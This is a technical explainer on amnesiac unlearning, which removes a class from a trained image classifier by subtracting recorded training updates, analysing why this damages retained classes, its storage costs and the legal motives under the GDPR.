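# Amnesiac unlearning: removing a class by subtracting recorded training updates, and the damage to retained classes

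## What it means to remove a class from a trained network

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. In class unlearning, the chosen data are all the examples of one class, such as every picture of an automobile, and the model should then behave as if it had trained only on the other classes. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) proposed a fast method called amnesiac unlearning, which records the changes that training makes to a model and later subtracts the ones that involved the unwanted data. The subtraction can end the model's ability to recognise a class in a single step, but it often damages recognition of the other classes too.

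### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks that sort small images. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, divided equally among ten classes that include automobile, truck, cat and ship. For each image, the network computes a score for each of the ten classes and picks the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the image and on the network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. ResNet-18, the network used in many of these experiments, has about 11 million weights.

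The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is computed by converting the scores into probabilities and taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss on an image is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

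Stochastic gradient descent is the standard way to bring the loss down. It works on one batch at a time, a batch being a small group of training examples from which the procedure computes one change to the weights:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_t}(x),\, y\big)$$

Here θ_t stands for all the weights before step t, B_t for the batch, and L for the loss on an image x with correct class y, given the network's output f(x). The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the batch's average loss, and the learning rate η, a small positive number, scales the size of the move. The gradient depends on the current weights, so the same batch would produce a different change earlier or later in training.

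An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps, and ten epochs take 5,000.

### Why deleting the files is not enough

Write Δ_t for the change that step t makes. The finished weights are then the random starting weights plus every change along the way:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Delta_t$$

The training images appear nowhere in this sum. They shaped the changes, and the changes stay in place when someone deletes the images.

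Deleting a training example from the disk does not remove its effect on a trained model's weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. The loss on an example with target y is ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. Training on an example with target 4 moves w from 0 to 2, and training on a second example with target 0 then moves it from 2 to 1. Deleting the first example leaves w at 1, whereas training on the second example alone would have left it at 0.

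In a real network, each example's influence is spread across millions of weights and thousands of training steps. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, describes each item's contribution to such a model as "diffuse" and the methods for tracing it as still being researched. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report for European regulators, gives some of the reasons. There is no reliable way to work out how one example changed a deep network's weights without heavy computation. Training also draws its batches in random order, and each update affects all later ones.

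### Why people want the influence gone

The legal motive comes from Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It requires whoever controls personal data to erase them "without undue delay" when the person asks and one of six grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Exceptions cover freedom of expression and public health, among others. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, lists erasure among the data rights that people exercise most often and notes many complaints about it (EDPB, 2026). In an earlier opinion, the board said that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous (EDPB, 2024), so an erasure request can apply to the model as well as the files.

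How much a person can demand is less clear. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report that some legal scholars find a basis in Article 17 for demanding that a company retrain its model without the data, while CNIL accepts that a company may in principle refuse when retraining costs too much. For example, CNIL would let a company refuse a public figure who wants to be removed from a large language model. But if an insurance model reveals the settlement of someone's claim, CNIL says the company must in principle offer a remedy.

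The other motive is to repair a model trained on bad data. Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe attackers who create a backdoor in a model by slipping malicious examples into its training set. Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong labels, also call for repair. Deleting the bad examples from the training set does not change a model that has already trained on them.

Neither motive is directly a reason to remove a whole class. An erasure request usually concerns one person, whose data may be only a few examples. Face recognition is an exception because, as Shrishak points out, all the images of one person can form a class. Researchers remove classes such as automobiles because, as Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, class labels make it easier to check whether an unlearning method worked. Class removal is therefore a convenient test of a method, and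 a fairly severe one, because a single class in CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the training data.

The class whose influence is to go is the forgotten class. The retained classes are all those that the model should still recognise afterwards.

### Retraining from scratch

The cleanest way to remove a class is to discard the model, delete that class's examples, draw new random weights and train on the remaining data. Gao and colleagues note that the field widely regards this retraining from scratch as the "gold standard". This is because no step of the new run uses the deleted examples, so they contribute no change to the sum above.

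Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-10 and retrained a network without it to set the standard for unlearning. Their original network correctly classified 93.98% of test images in both the forgotten class and the retained classes. The retrained network scored 94.74% on the retained classes and zero on the forgotten one. The small gain is unsurprising, since nine classes are easier to tell apart than ten. The retrained network never predicts the forgotten class because no training image carried that label, so every training step that changed the label's score lowered it.

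A network retrained without automobiles still assigns every automobile to some class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that it tends to choose trucks, the most similar class left. An unlearning method that faithfully imitates retraining would therefore reproduce this pattern of errors as well as the zero accuracy on automobiles. In some problems, zero accuracy is the wrong target. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) treats cases in which the forgotten group is part of a broader label that remains, such as aquarium fish within "fish". A retrained network often still scores fairly high on the forgotten group in these cases, because it learned the broader label from the examples that remain.

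Starting weights and batch order are random, so two networks retrained on identical data finish with different weights. Retraining therefore defines a range of acceptable models rather than a single correct one. For this reason, Shrishak doubts that being indistinguishable from a retrained model is the right target. Most researchers use that target anyway, and it is hard to see what else would work as well.

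Retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes well under a day on one graphics processor, but retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and each new request requires it again. CNIL suggests handling several requests in one periodic retraining. The GDPR normally allows a month to respond, and two more for complex cases. Retraining also requires the developer to still have the training data.

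Continuing to train the existing network on only the retained classes is much weaker than retraining from scratch, though the two are easy to confuse. Graves and colleagues call this "naive retraining" and use it as their baseline. After ten further epochs on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, their network still recognised about 40% of the images in the class to be removed. Gao and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10, where the network still recognised 47.67%. Training on other data does not directly penalise recognising the old class, and the weights used to recognise it largely survive.

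### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch. Full retraining does this by definition, but other methods require less computation if the developer plans ahead. In SISA training, which Shrishak considers the best-known approach, the developer divides the data into separate shards and trains one sub-model on each. To delete an example, the developer then retrains only the sub-model whose shard held it. This works well for single examples, but removing a whole class is harder. If the images in the class are scattered randomly across the shards, every sub-model has trained on some of them and must be retrained, so SISA saves little computation. Placing all the images of a class in one shard would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to predict which class would need to be removed.

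Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished weights until the model resembles a retrained one. Relabelling does this by continuing training on the forgotten data with random wrong labels. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the gradient descent update, which raises the loss on the forgotten data. Amnesiac unlearning is also approximate in Shrishak's classification and most others. These methods take far less computation than retraining, but they generally don't guarantee that the result matches a retrained model, so someone has to test it afterwards.

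### Two demands and two numbers

A class-unlearning method must leave the network with little or no ability to recognise the forgotten class, without changing its ability to recognise the retained classes. These demands conflict because the classes share the same weights. The parts of the network that respond to wheels and windscreens help it recognise both trucks and automobiles, and a change large enough to ruin one class can easily damage similar ones. Grasshoff and colleagues call severe losses of this kind "catastrophic unlearning". They also note that it is legally unsettled whether a company may refuse an erasure request on the ground that complying would wreck its model.

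Each demand is easy to meet alone. Leaving the network untouched fully preserves the retained classes, and overwriting the weights with random numbers destroys the forgotten class along with everything else. Real methods sometimes come close to the second case. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny applied gradient ascent to a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, drawn from all ten classes, without using the rest of the data. Accuracy fell to 4.77% on the chosen images and to 5.07% on the remaining training images. Judged by the first figure alone, the forgetting would seem very thorough.

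Tests of class unlearning measure accuracy on the forgotten class and, separately, retained accuracy, which is the share of examples from the retained classes that the model classifies correctly. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) measures retained accuracy on test images, which were not used in training, to check whether the model can still classify new examples of the retained classes.

To interpret these numbers, a reader needs to know what a useless model would score. With ten equally common classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. After one class is removed, guessing among the remaining nine gives 11.1% accuracy on images of those nine. A network that answers "truck" for every image also gets 11.1%, because it is right only on the trucks. The first three rows below are measurements by Gao and colleagues on CIFAR-10; the others are arithmetic.

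| Model | Retained accuracy | Accuracy on the forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.98% | 93.98% |
| Retrained from scratch | 94.74% | 0.00% |
| Training continued on retained classes | 94.26% | 47.67% |
| Random guess among ten labels | 10% | 10% |
| Random guess among nine retained labels | 11.1% | 0% |
| "Truck" for every image | 11.1% | 0% |

The models in the last two rows match the retrained network on the forgotten class, though neither can classify anything. A zero in that column therefore shows only that the model does not predict that label. Even when retained accuracy is high, a zero is weak evidence that the class has been removed. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) warn in *Source-Free Class Relearning* that the structure that separated the class from the others may survive inside the network.

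The floor for retained accuracy is chance, which depends on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10's 9,000 retained test images, random guessing among the nine retained labels would usually score between about 10.5% and 11.8%, so a score in that range is no evidence of any remaining ability. On CIFAR-100, guessing among the 99 remaining classes gives about 1%, and *Representation Unlearning* reports one method whose retained accuracy fell to 1.2%.

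Pooling all ten classes into one accuracy figure would hide the distinction. The retrained network in the table scores zero on a tenth of the test images and 94.74% on the rest, or about 85.3% overall. A network that had forgotten no class but had become somewhat worse at all of them could have the same overall accuracy.

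## How updates are recorded and subtracted

Training adds a series of updates to a network's weights, so an owner who records each update can later subtract some of them. Graves and colleagues published this method, amnesiac unlearning, in the 2021 proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

### What the owner records during training

The owner keeps two records while the network trains. One is a list of which examples were in which batch, which the owner can organise by example, by class or in any other convenient way. The other holds each batch's recorded update, meaning the change in the weights that the batch caused at that point in training. The simplest way to obtain it is to copy the weights before the step and subtract them from the weights after it:

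$$\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$$

The list has to distinguish epochs as well as batches. Training normally shuffles the examples before each epoch, so the tenth batch contains different images in each epoch. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore give every batch in every epoch its own set of examples. Gogineni and Nadimi (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, use one set of batch numbers for all epochs in their formula, which is correct only if each batch keeps the same examples throughout training.

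### What happens on a deletion request

When a request arrives, the owner looks up every affected batch, meaning every batch that contained at least one of the examples to be forgotten. The owner adds up the recorded updates of these batches and subtracts the total from the finished weights. Let F be the set of examples to forget and A(F) the set of training steps whose batches contained any of them. The new weights θ′ are then

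$$\theta' = \theta_T - \sum_{t \in A(F)} \Delta_t = \theta_0 + \sum_{t \notin A(F)} \Delta_t$$

The trained weights θ_T are the starting weights θ_0 plus all the updates, so subtracting the updates of the affected batches leaves θ_0 plus the updates of the unaffected batches. If every batch is affected, only the random starting weights remain.

The result is an ordinary network of the same size, ready for use. The subtraction requires no gradients or training images, so it works even if the owner has already deleted the images. The owner subtracts each affected batch's whole update once, whether the batch contained one forgotten example or fifty, including the part that came from other examples.

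In the one-weight example from the previous section, the recorded updates are +2 and −1, and the final weight is 1. Subtracting the first update gives −1, but training on the second example alone gives 0. Graves and colleagues warn that if an owner trains on batches b₀, b₁ and b₂ and then undoes b₁, the result differs from a model trained on b₀ and b₂ alone, because "the parameter updates from learning on b₂ will be different".

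Graves et al. designed the method for cases where few batches are affected, and they expected the discrepancy to be small in those cases. Their typical user is a model owner who has to protect one person with a single record in the training data. When more batches are affected, they say, the network needs some repair training, meaning further training on retained data after the subtraction. They also tried the method on whole classes, but concluded that it suits a small number of examples better than a class that makes up a tenth of the data. Removing a class from CIFAR-10 therefore goes beyond what they recommend.

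### Several requests

Deletion requests usually arrive one at a time. Becker and Liebig point out that an owner who handles them separately ends up with the same weights as one who collects them and handles them together. This is because addition and subtraction give the same total in any order, apart from tiny rounding errors. For two requests F and G:

$$\theta_T - \sum_{t \in A(F)} \Delta_t - \sum_{t \in A(G) \setminus A(F)} \Delta_t = \theta_T - \sum_{t \in A(F \cup G)} \Delta_t$$

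The sum for the second request leaves out the batches that the first request already covered. For example, suppose one person's images were in batches 1 and 3 and another's were in batches 3 and 4. The first request removes updates 1 and 3, so the second should remove only update 4. Applying the basic formula separately to each request would subtract update 3 twice, leaving the weights wrong by that update.

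Becker and Liebig also note that the owner no longer needs an update after subtracting it. Discarding used updates prevents the owner from subtracting them twice. It also matters for privacy, because anyone who has the used updates can add them back and recover the original model exactly.

The order of deletion requests can matter if the owner does repair training between them. Repair updates depend on the weights at the time, so repair after one request produces different updates than repair after two. The owner also has to record the repair updates, because a later request may concern an example in the repair data.

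### How much storage the log takes

Each update contains one number for every weight, so it is as large as the network. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, which take up 45 MB at 4 bytes each. With batches of 128, an epoch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images produces 391 updates. Ten epochs produce 3,910 updates, or about 175 GB. The images themselves take up about 0.15 GB uncompressed, so the recorded updates are more than a thousand times as large as the data. The list of which images were in each batch adds only about 2 MB.

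Graves and colleagues acknowledge the storage cost but argue that it is usually lower than the cost of retraining, because mass storage is cheap. That is doubtful for small networks. Training a ResNet-18 for ten epochs takes minutes on a modern graphics processor, and just reading a 175 GB log at 1 GB per second takes about three minutes. The comparison isn't obviously better for larger models, since the size of the log and the computation for retraining both grow with the number of weights and the number of steps.

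For a large language model with 8 billion weights, a log of 100,000 training steps would take up 3.2 million GB at 4 bytes per weight. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, call such a log prohibitive and know of no one who has used amnesiac unlearning on a large language model. They also object that a developer must decide to keep the log before training starts, so the method cannot help with models that already exist.

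Graves and colleagues note that a model owner who knows in advance which examples might need to be removed can store only the updates from batches containing those examples. One image appears in one batch per epoch, so ten epochs produce ten updates, or about 450 MB. A person with 20 images contributes to at most 200 updates, or 9 GB. For a whole CIFAR-10 class, this method saves almost no storage, because nearly every batch of 128 contains some of the class's images.

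To remove a class, however, the owner needs only the sum of the updates from batches containing it. The owner could therefore keep one running total per class and add each update to the total of every class in its batch. Ten totals would take up 450 MB, compared with 175 GB for the separate updates, and would be enough to remove any one class. Removing two classes this way would fail because most batches contain images from both, so subtracting both totals would remove those updates twice.

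Other methods reduce storage by changing what the owner records:

- Partial amnesiac unlearning, proposed by Gogineni and Nadimi, stores and later subtracts only some entries of each update, chosen layer by layer. It needs 75% less storage on average, which would reduce 175 GB to about 44 GB.
- *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a log for replaying the training run. Each record takes up 32 bytes and includes the learning rate and the seed for the random choices made at that point. At one record per batch, 3,910 records would take up about 125 KB, plus a list of example identifiers. In return, the owner has to keep the training data and repeat much of the computation.
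- Rezaei and colleagues use checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training. They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data and train it on that data. They then subtract a multiple of the resulting change from the finished weights. This needs no special log, but the change is an estimate made afterwards, and it may differ from the one that occurred in the original training run.

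### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the weights, but training also changes the running averages stored in ResNet-18's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals inside the network, using the mean and variance of the current batch during training and the running averages afterwards. Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, point out that these averages are part of the finished network, although gradient steps don't update them. Subtracting weight updates therefore leaves them unchanged, and they still fit the old weights and all ten classes.

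Shen and Li tested whether such leftovers matter by recomputing the averages on retained data in 221 published networks from unlearning research, without changing any weights. Accuracy on the forgotten data shifted by more than 1.2 percentage points in 47 of them, mainly because the old averages no longer fitted the weights after unlearning. Traces of the removed data in the averages had almost no effect. Shen and Li did not test subtraction, but it can change the weights a lot, so the mismatch could well be larger with that method.

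An owner could also record the changes to the running averages and subtract them. This is risky because subtraction can make a running variance negative, which would make the layer unusable. Recomputing the averages from retained data is safer, but the owner must keep some of that data.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can have a memory as well. Plain stochastic gradient descent has none, but many developers add momentum, which moves the weights along a fading sum of recent gradients:

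$$v_t = 0.9\,v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \Delta_t = -\eta\, v_t$$

With momentum set to 0.9, a common choice, the gradient g_t from batch t contributes −ηg_t to its own batch's update, where η is the learning rate. It contributes 0.9 times as much to the next update, 0.81 times as much to the one after that, and so on. These contributions add up to ten times the first, so only a tenth of the batch's direct effect is in its own recorded update. The rest is in later updates, which the model's owner subtracts only if their batches also contain data to be removed. This makes momentum a particular problem for removing a single record, the use that Graves and colleagues had in mind.

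The optimiser's memory also affects any later training. Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, studied this effect in online L-BFGS, an optimiser that stores how the gradient changed over recent steps. In one simulation with recently added data, correcting only the weights reduced the initial error from 330.5 to 122.8, where zero means that both weights and memory match a run without the deleted data. The total error over the following steps fell by a much smaller proportion. Replaying the recent steps without the deleted data eliminated the error. These results concern simple convex problems rather than deep networks, but they suggest that an owner should start repair training with a fresh optimiser.

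### Relabelling and the confusion of names

Graves and colleagues proposed relabelling in the same paper. To remove a class, the owner gives each of its training images a random wrong label, so one image of an automobile might be labelled a ship and the next a cat. To remove individual examples, the owner takes them out of the dataset and inserts a few copies of each with random wrong labels.

Relabelling works because the wrong labels have no pattern that the network can generalise. If each automobile is equally likely to have any of the nine other labels, the average loss is lowest when the network gives each of those labels a probability of 1/9 and "automobile" a probability of zero. The loss is then ln 9, or about 2.2. A network retrained without automobiles instead gives "truck" a higher probability than the other labels when shown an automobile.

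Relabelling needs no log, so an owner can use it on any finished network. It requires keeping the unwanted data a little longer, which Graves and colleagues consider acceptable given the GDPR's one-month deadline. On CIFAR-100, relabelling took about five epochs to remove nearly all of their network's ability to recognise the class, whereas subtraction removed it immediately. Graves and colleagues recommend relabelling for larger amounts of data, because accuracy on the other classes stayed high without repair.

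After relabelling, Graves and colleagues trained on the whole modified dataset, in which the retained examples keep their correct labels. Later, Gogineni and Nadimi trained only on the relabelled examples, as does *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). This gives the network less protection against damage to the retained classes.

The names cause more confusion. Graves and colleagues called relabelling "unlearning" and reserved "amnesiac unlearning" for subtraction, but their paper's title, *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, covers both. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) compared their method with several others, including relabelling, which they call "amnesiac". They knew about the subtraction method but objected to its overhead, and they compared only methods that work on already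 trained networks. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) also uses "AMN" for relabelling.

| Source | Name for subtracting updates | Name for relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Graves and colleagues | Amnesiac unlearning | Unlearning |
| Becker and Liebig | Amnesiac unlearning | – |
| Gogineni and Nadimi | Amnesiac unlearning | Label-flipping |
| Foster and colleagues | – | Amnesiac |
| *Conformal Unlearning* | – | AMN |
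| *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* | – | RL |

A result labeled "amnesiac" in a table is evidence about subtraction only if the researchers recorded updates during training. If they started from a finished network without a log, they had no recorded updates to subtract, so high accuracy on the retained classes is not evidence that subtraction leaves those classes undamaged.

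## What a recorded update contains besides the forgotten class

A recorded update is computed from a whole batch, so subtracting it removes what the network learned from every example in that batch. The damage to retained classes depends on how many batches contain the forgotten class and what else those batches contain. With ordinary shuffling and common batch sizes, a class that makes up a tenth of the data appears in nearly every batch.

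### The share of affected batches

Suppose the forgotten class makes up a share p of the training data, and the owner fills each batch with b examples at random. Each example has a probability of 1 − p of belonging to some other class. A batch is unaffected only if all b of its examples do, which has a probability of (1 − p)^b. The expected share of affected batches is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^b$$

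This treats the draws as independent. An epoch uses each example once, so each draw slightly changes the mix of the remaining examples, but with 50,000 images the difference is negligible.

On CIFAR-10, p is 0.1. With batches of 128, the chance that a batch contains no automobiles is 0.9^128, or about one in 720,000. A ten-epoch run has 3,910 batches. The last batch of each epoch has only 80 images, but the chance that at least one batch in the run contains no automobiles is still less than 1%.

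Subtracting every affected update will therefore almost certainly return the model to its random starting weights, which the owner could have had without keeping a log.

The table shows how the share changes with the batch size. The last column is for a single image.

| Batch size | One class of ten | One class of a hundred | One image in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.002% |
| 6 | 47% | 6% | 0.01% |
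| 32 | 97% | 28% | 0.06% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 0.13% |
| 128 | 99.9999% | 72% | 0.26% |

Gogineni and Nadimi report that amnesiac unlearning harms the retained classes more when batches are larger. One reason, according to the formula, is that a larger batch is more likely to include the forgotten class. With ten classes, making batches smaller helps little, because even with six images per batch the owner would have to subtract almost half of the updates.

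Removing a single record, the case Graves and colleagues had in mind, is much easier than removing a class if the dataset is large. With batches of 128, one image affects only one of the 391 batches in each epoch. But Becker and Liebig trained on only 1,000 images, 100 from each class. With batches of 64, their CIFAR-10 networks took 16 steps per epoch, so one image affected a sixteenth of all updates. Subtracting those updates reduced retained accuracy to about chance.

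When Becker and Liebig removed a whole class from the same networks, they subtracted almost all of the training updates. Of the 3,200 updates made over 200 epochs, only about six came from batches without the class, if they shuffled the data at random. They also tracked a score based on the gradients of the loss on the forgotten images. As they removed more of the class, the score moved towards its value in the untrained network, which they attribute to the growing number of subtracted updates.

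### Whose learning the subtraction removes

A CIFAR-10 batch of 128 images contains, on average, about 13 from the forgotten class and 115 from retained classes. The update averages the gradients of all 128, so about nine-tenths of those gradients come from retained classes. Their share of the update's size may be larger or smaller, because gradients vary in size and can partly cancel out.

Gogineni and Nadimi say that retained accuracy falls mainly because the subtracted updates include contributions from retained data in the same batches as the forgotten class.

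When the forgotten class is rarer, fewer batches contain it, but retained images make up more of each affected batch. On CIFAR-100, an affected batch of 128 contains, on average, fewer than two images of the forgotten class and about 126 images of other classes. To remove 1% of the training data, the owner subtracts updates that include about 72% of the training on the other classes.

Forgetting a single image removes little training overall, but shuffling determines which retained images are affected and how much. If the owner reshuffles before each epoch, the image shares its batch with 127 different images each time, apart from occasional repeats. After ten epochs, subtracting the recorded updates removes about a tenth of the direct contribution that each of up to 1,270 retained images made to training. If the batches stay fixed, the same 127 images lose their entire direct contribution,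 much as if the owner had deleted them too.

### The shares that studies report

Published experiments often report far fewer affected batches than random shuffling would produce. Graves and colleagues say that removing one CIFAR-100 class meant removing about 6% of the batches. Under random shuffling, that share would require batches of about six images, or more than 8,000 steps per epoch. With batches of 128, the share would be 72%.

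The 6% could also have come from partly sorted batches, with the class making up about a sixth of each batch it was in. Or Graves and colleagues could have subtracted only some of the affected updates, such as those from about one epoch in twelve. Neither their paper nor the overview they wrote for their published code gives the batch size or explains how they formed or selected the batches.

The same question applies to their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After the subtraction, accuracy on the other nine digits fell only slightly. If the batches were random and of any usual size, nearly all of them would have contained the unwanted digit, and subtracting them all would have left an essentially untrained network. Graves and colleagues say that in a related MNIST experiment they subtracted every batch containing the digit. If they did the same here, the batches must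 have been very small or not randomly mixed.

Gogineni and Nadimi used batches of 128 and datasets with ten or eleven classes, so random shuffling would have put the forgotten class in almost every batch. Yet their plots of accuracy against the percentage of affected batches cover only 2% to 10%. Even if they had grouped the CIFAR-10 images by class, a whole class would have filled at least about a tenth of the batches, so for the lower values they must have removed only part of the class or only some of its batches. They do not report which they did or how they formed the batches.

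Their main comparison is also hard to reconcile with full subtraction of random batches. Three MNIST networks still classified 60% to 75% of the retained digits correctly afterwards, whereas untrained weights would score near chance. The article also describes the forgotten class disappearing "within 2 to 3 epochs", although the subtraction needs only one step. Perhaps they subtracted the updates one recorded epoch at a time, but this is a guess.

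An owner who shuffles normally should therefore not expect the damage from removing a CIFAR-10 class to match what these studies report at 6% or 10% of batches, because close to 100% of batches contain examples of that class.

### A batch that contains only the forgotten class

If all 128 images in a batch are automobiles, subtracting the batch's update removes no training on retained images, but it can still change how the network classifies them. The same would be true if the owner recorded each class's part of the gradient separately and subtracted only the automobiles' part.

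An update recorded for one class also contains information useful to other classes, partly because the classes share weights. Gogineni and Nadimi point to the early layers in particular, so some of the changes made there by training on a batch of automobile images probably also help the model recognize trucks and ships.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, measured how much classes share weights in a trained ResNet-18. For each CIFAR-10 class, they found the half of the weights with the largest gradients on that class's images. They compared these halves using the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.397 between two classes, compared with 0.333 for two random halves. This means that about 57% of the weights in one class's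 half were also in another's, compared with 50% by chance.

The overlap with the half chosen using all the retained data was almost the same, at 0.395. If automobiles had their own set of weights, the overlap should have been well below chance.

The gradients for the forgotten class and the retained data were also concentrated in the same part of the network. Habbati and colleagues found that the last two of ResNet-18's four main stages and the final classifier accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient on the forgotten class and 95% on the retained data. The earlier layers still matter. When Habbati and colleagues froze the last stage and the classifier, relabelling could change only a quarter of the weights but still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to between 0% and 4%.

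This is indirect evidence about subtraction, which Habbati and colleagues did not test. They measured the gradients of a finished network, whereas recorded updates come from every stage of training. They also caution that two sets of weights can overlap without having the same effect on the network.

### How subtraction shifts the other classes' scores

The effect on the final layer is easier to work out. This layer computes the score of class k as z_k = w_k · h, where h is a list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image and w_k is a list of weights for that class. (There is usually a constant term too, which behaves in the same way.) Let q_k be the probability that the network gives to class k, and y the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is then the predicted probability minus the label:

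$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = q_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Suppose the network gives a training picture of an automobile a probability of 0.60 for "automobile", 0.30 for "truck" and 0.02 for "ship". The gradients for these three scores are −0.40, 0.30 and 0.02. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so the step raises the automobile score and lowers all the others. It lowers the truck score 15 times as much as the ship score.

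Subtracting the update reverses these changes, and the effect is not limited to pictures of automobiles. Take any other image, with features h′. With plain stochastic gradient descent, removing the first picture's contribution to the final layer changes the second image's score for class k by

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\big(q_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)\; h \cdot h'$$

where η is the learning rate. In ResNet-18, the features at this point are averages of numbers that cannot be negative, so h · h′ cannot be negative either. If it is above zero, the automobile score falls and the score of every retained class rises.

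The rise in scores does harm because it is unequal across the nine retained classes and so can change their ranking. In this example, the truck score on a photograph of a ship rises 15 times as much as the ship score. Subtracting enough updates like this one will make the network label the ship a truck.

The size of the imbalance depends on when the update took place. At the start of training, the network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so training on an automobile image lowers the other nine scores almost equally. Later, the network confuses automobiles mainly with similar classes, and the changes become uneven. Once it classifies automobiles with near certainty, the gradients on them are small. Much of the uneven shift therefore probably comes from updates made between the start of training and this last stage.

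In ordinary training, these shifts do no lasting harm because other batches balance them. For example, training on pictures of trucks raises the truck score, and training on pictures of automobiles lowers it. Subtracting the automobile updates removes only the decreases. It leaves the truck updates unchanged, even though they would have been different if the network had never seen an automobile.

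The algebra covers only the final layer, and none of these studies has tested subtraction on batches known to contain a single class. Any estimate of the harm such a subtraction would do in a full network is therefore an inference. The harm could be small if the network separates the retained classes by a wide margin.

Gogineni and Nadimi's results show very uneven damage. After they removed the digit 3 from a small two-layer network, it recognised 99.6% of nines but only 0.4% of sevens, which is consistent with some scores rising much more than others. However, a ResNet-9 that lost the same digit showed the opposite pattern, recognising 98.4% of sevens and 0.1% of nines. Resemblance between digits cannot explain both results by itself. The affected batches probably also contained other digits, and the missing training on those digits may have mattered more than resemblance.

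### Grouping likely deletions

If the owner can predict which examples people will ask to delete, putting those examples in the same batches reduces the number of batches affected. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) suggests this for amnesiac unlearning, adapting the idea from SISA training, in which an owner can put likely deletions in the same shards. The stated aim is to reduce the computation needed for a deletion, but grouping should also protect retained data.

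Sorting a CIFAR-10 class into its own batches of 128 would reduce the number of batches containing that class from nearly all 391 per epoch to 40. For a CIFAR-100 class, the number would fall from about 283 to 4.

Grouping also helps with individual requests. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images belong to people who seem likely to ask for deletion, and 20 of those 500 eventually have to be removed. With random shuffling, those 20 would be spread over about 20 batches per epoch, which contain about 2,500 images in total. If the owner had grouped the 500 images, the 20 would be in at most four batches per epoch, with about 500 images. Grouping doesn't help when only one image has to be removed, because one batch per epoch is already the minimum.

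If the groups stay the same throughout training, the log can be smaller too. Zhang and colleagues add up each batch's updates over all epochs and store only the total. For a ResNet-18 with 391 fixed batches, the totals would take about 18 GB, compared with 175 GB for storing ten epochs of updates separately.

The difficulty is that the owner has to predict, before training, who will request deletion. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to do so. Grouping by such traits would concentrate the damage, since each request would also remove training on other people in the same group. The model might then become less accurate for that group, though Zhang and colleagues do not report separate results for grouped batches.

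One paper tested amnesiac unlearning on three datasets of personal records, including one for predicting income, and found little loss of accuracy even after deleting 20% of the records at random. This is surprising because, with random batches of 32, such a deletion would affect 99.9% of the updates, and subtracting them all would leave an almost untrained network. The paper does not state the batch size or whether repair training followed the subtraction. Accuracy is also a weak test on some of this data. In the bank dataset, only about 2% of the records have the negative label, so a model that always predicts the positive label would be right about 98% of the time.

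Grouping examples by class may also make the original training worse. A batch containing only automobiles pushes the network towards predicting "automobile" for every image, which later batches have to correct. A mixed batch gives a better estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. A network with batch normalisation would also normalise an all-automobile batch using statistics from automobiles alone, but would use averages over all classes after training.

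None of these studies measured how much grouping batches reduces accuracy in amnesiac unlearning. The nearest evidence is from Gogineni and Nadimi's tests of SISA, in which accuracy fell significantly when the shards were not randomly mixed. Grouping batches probably reduces accuracy less, because the network still trains on every class, while each SISA sub-model trains only on its own shard.

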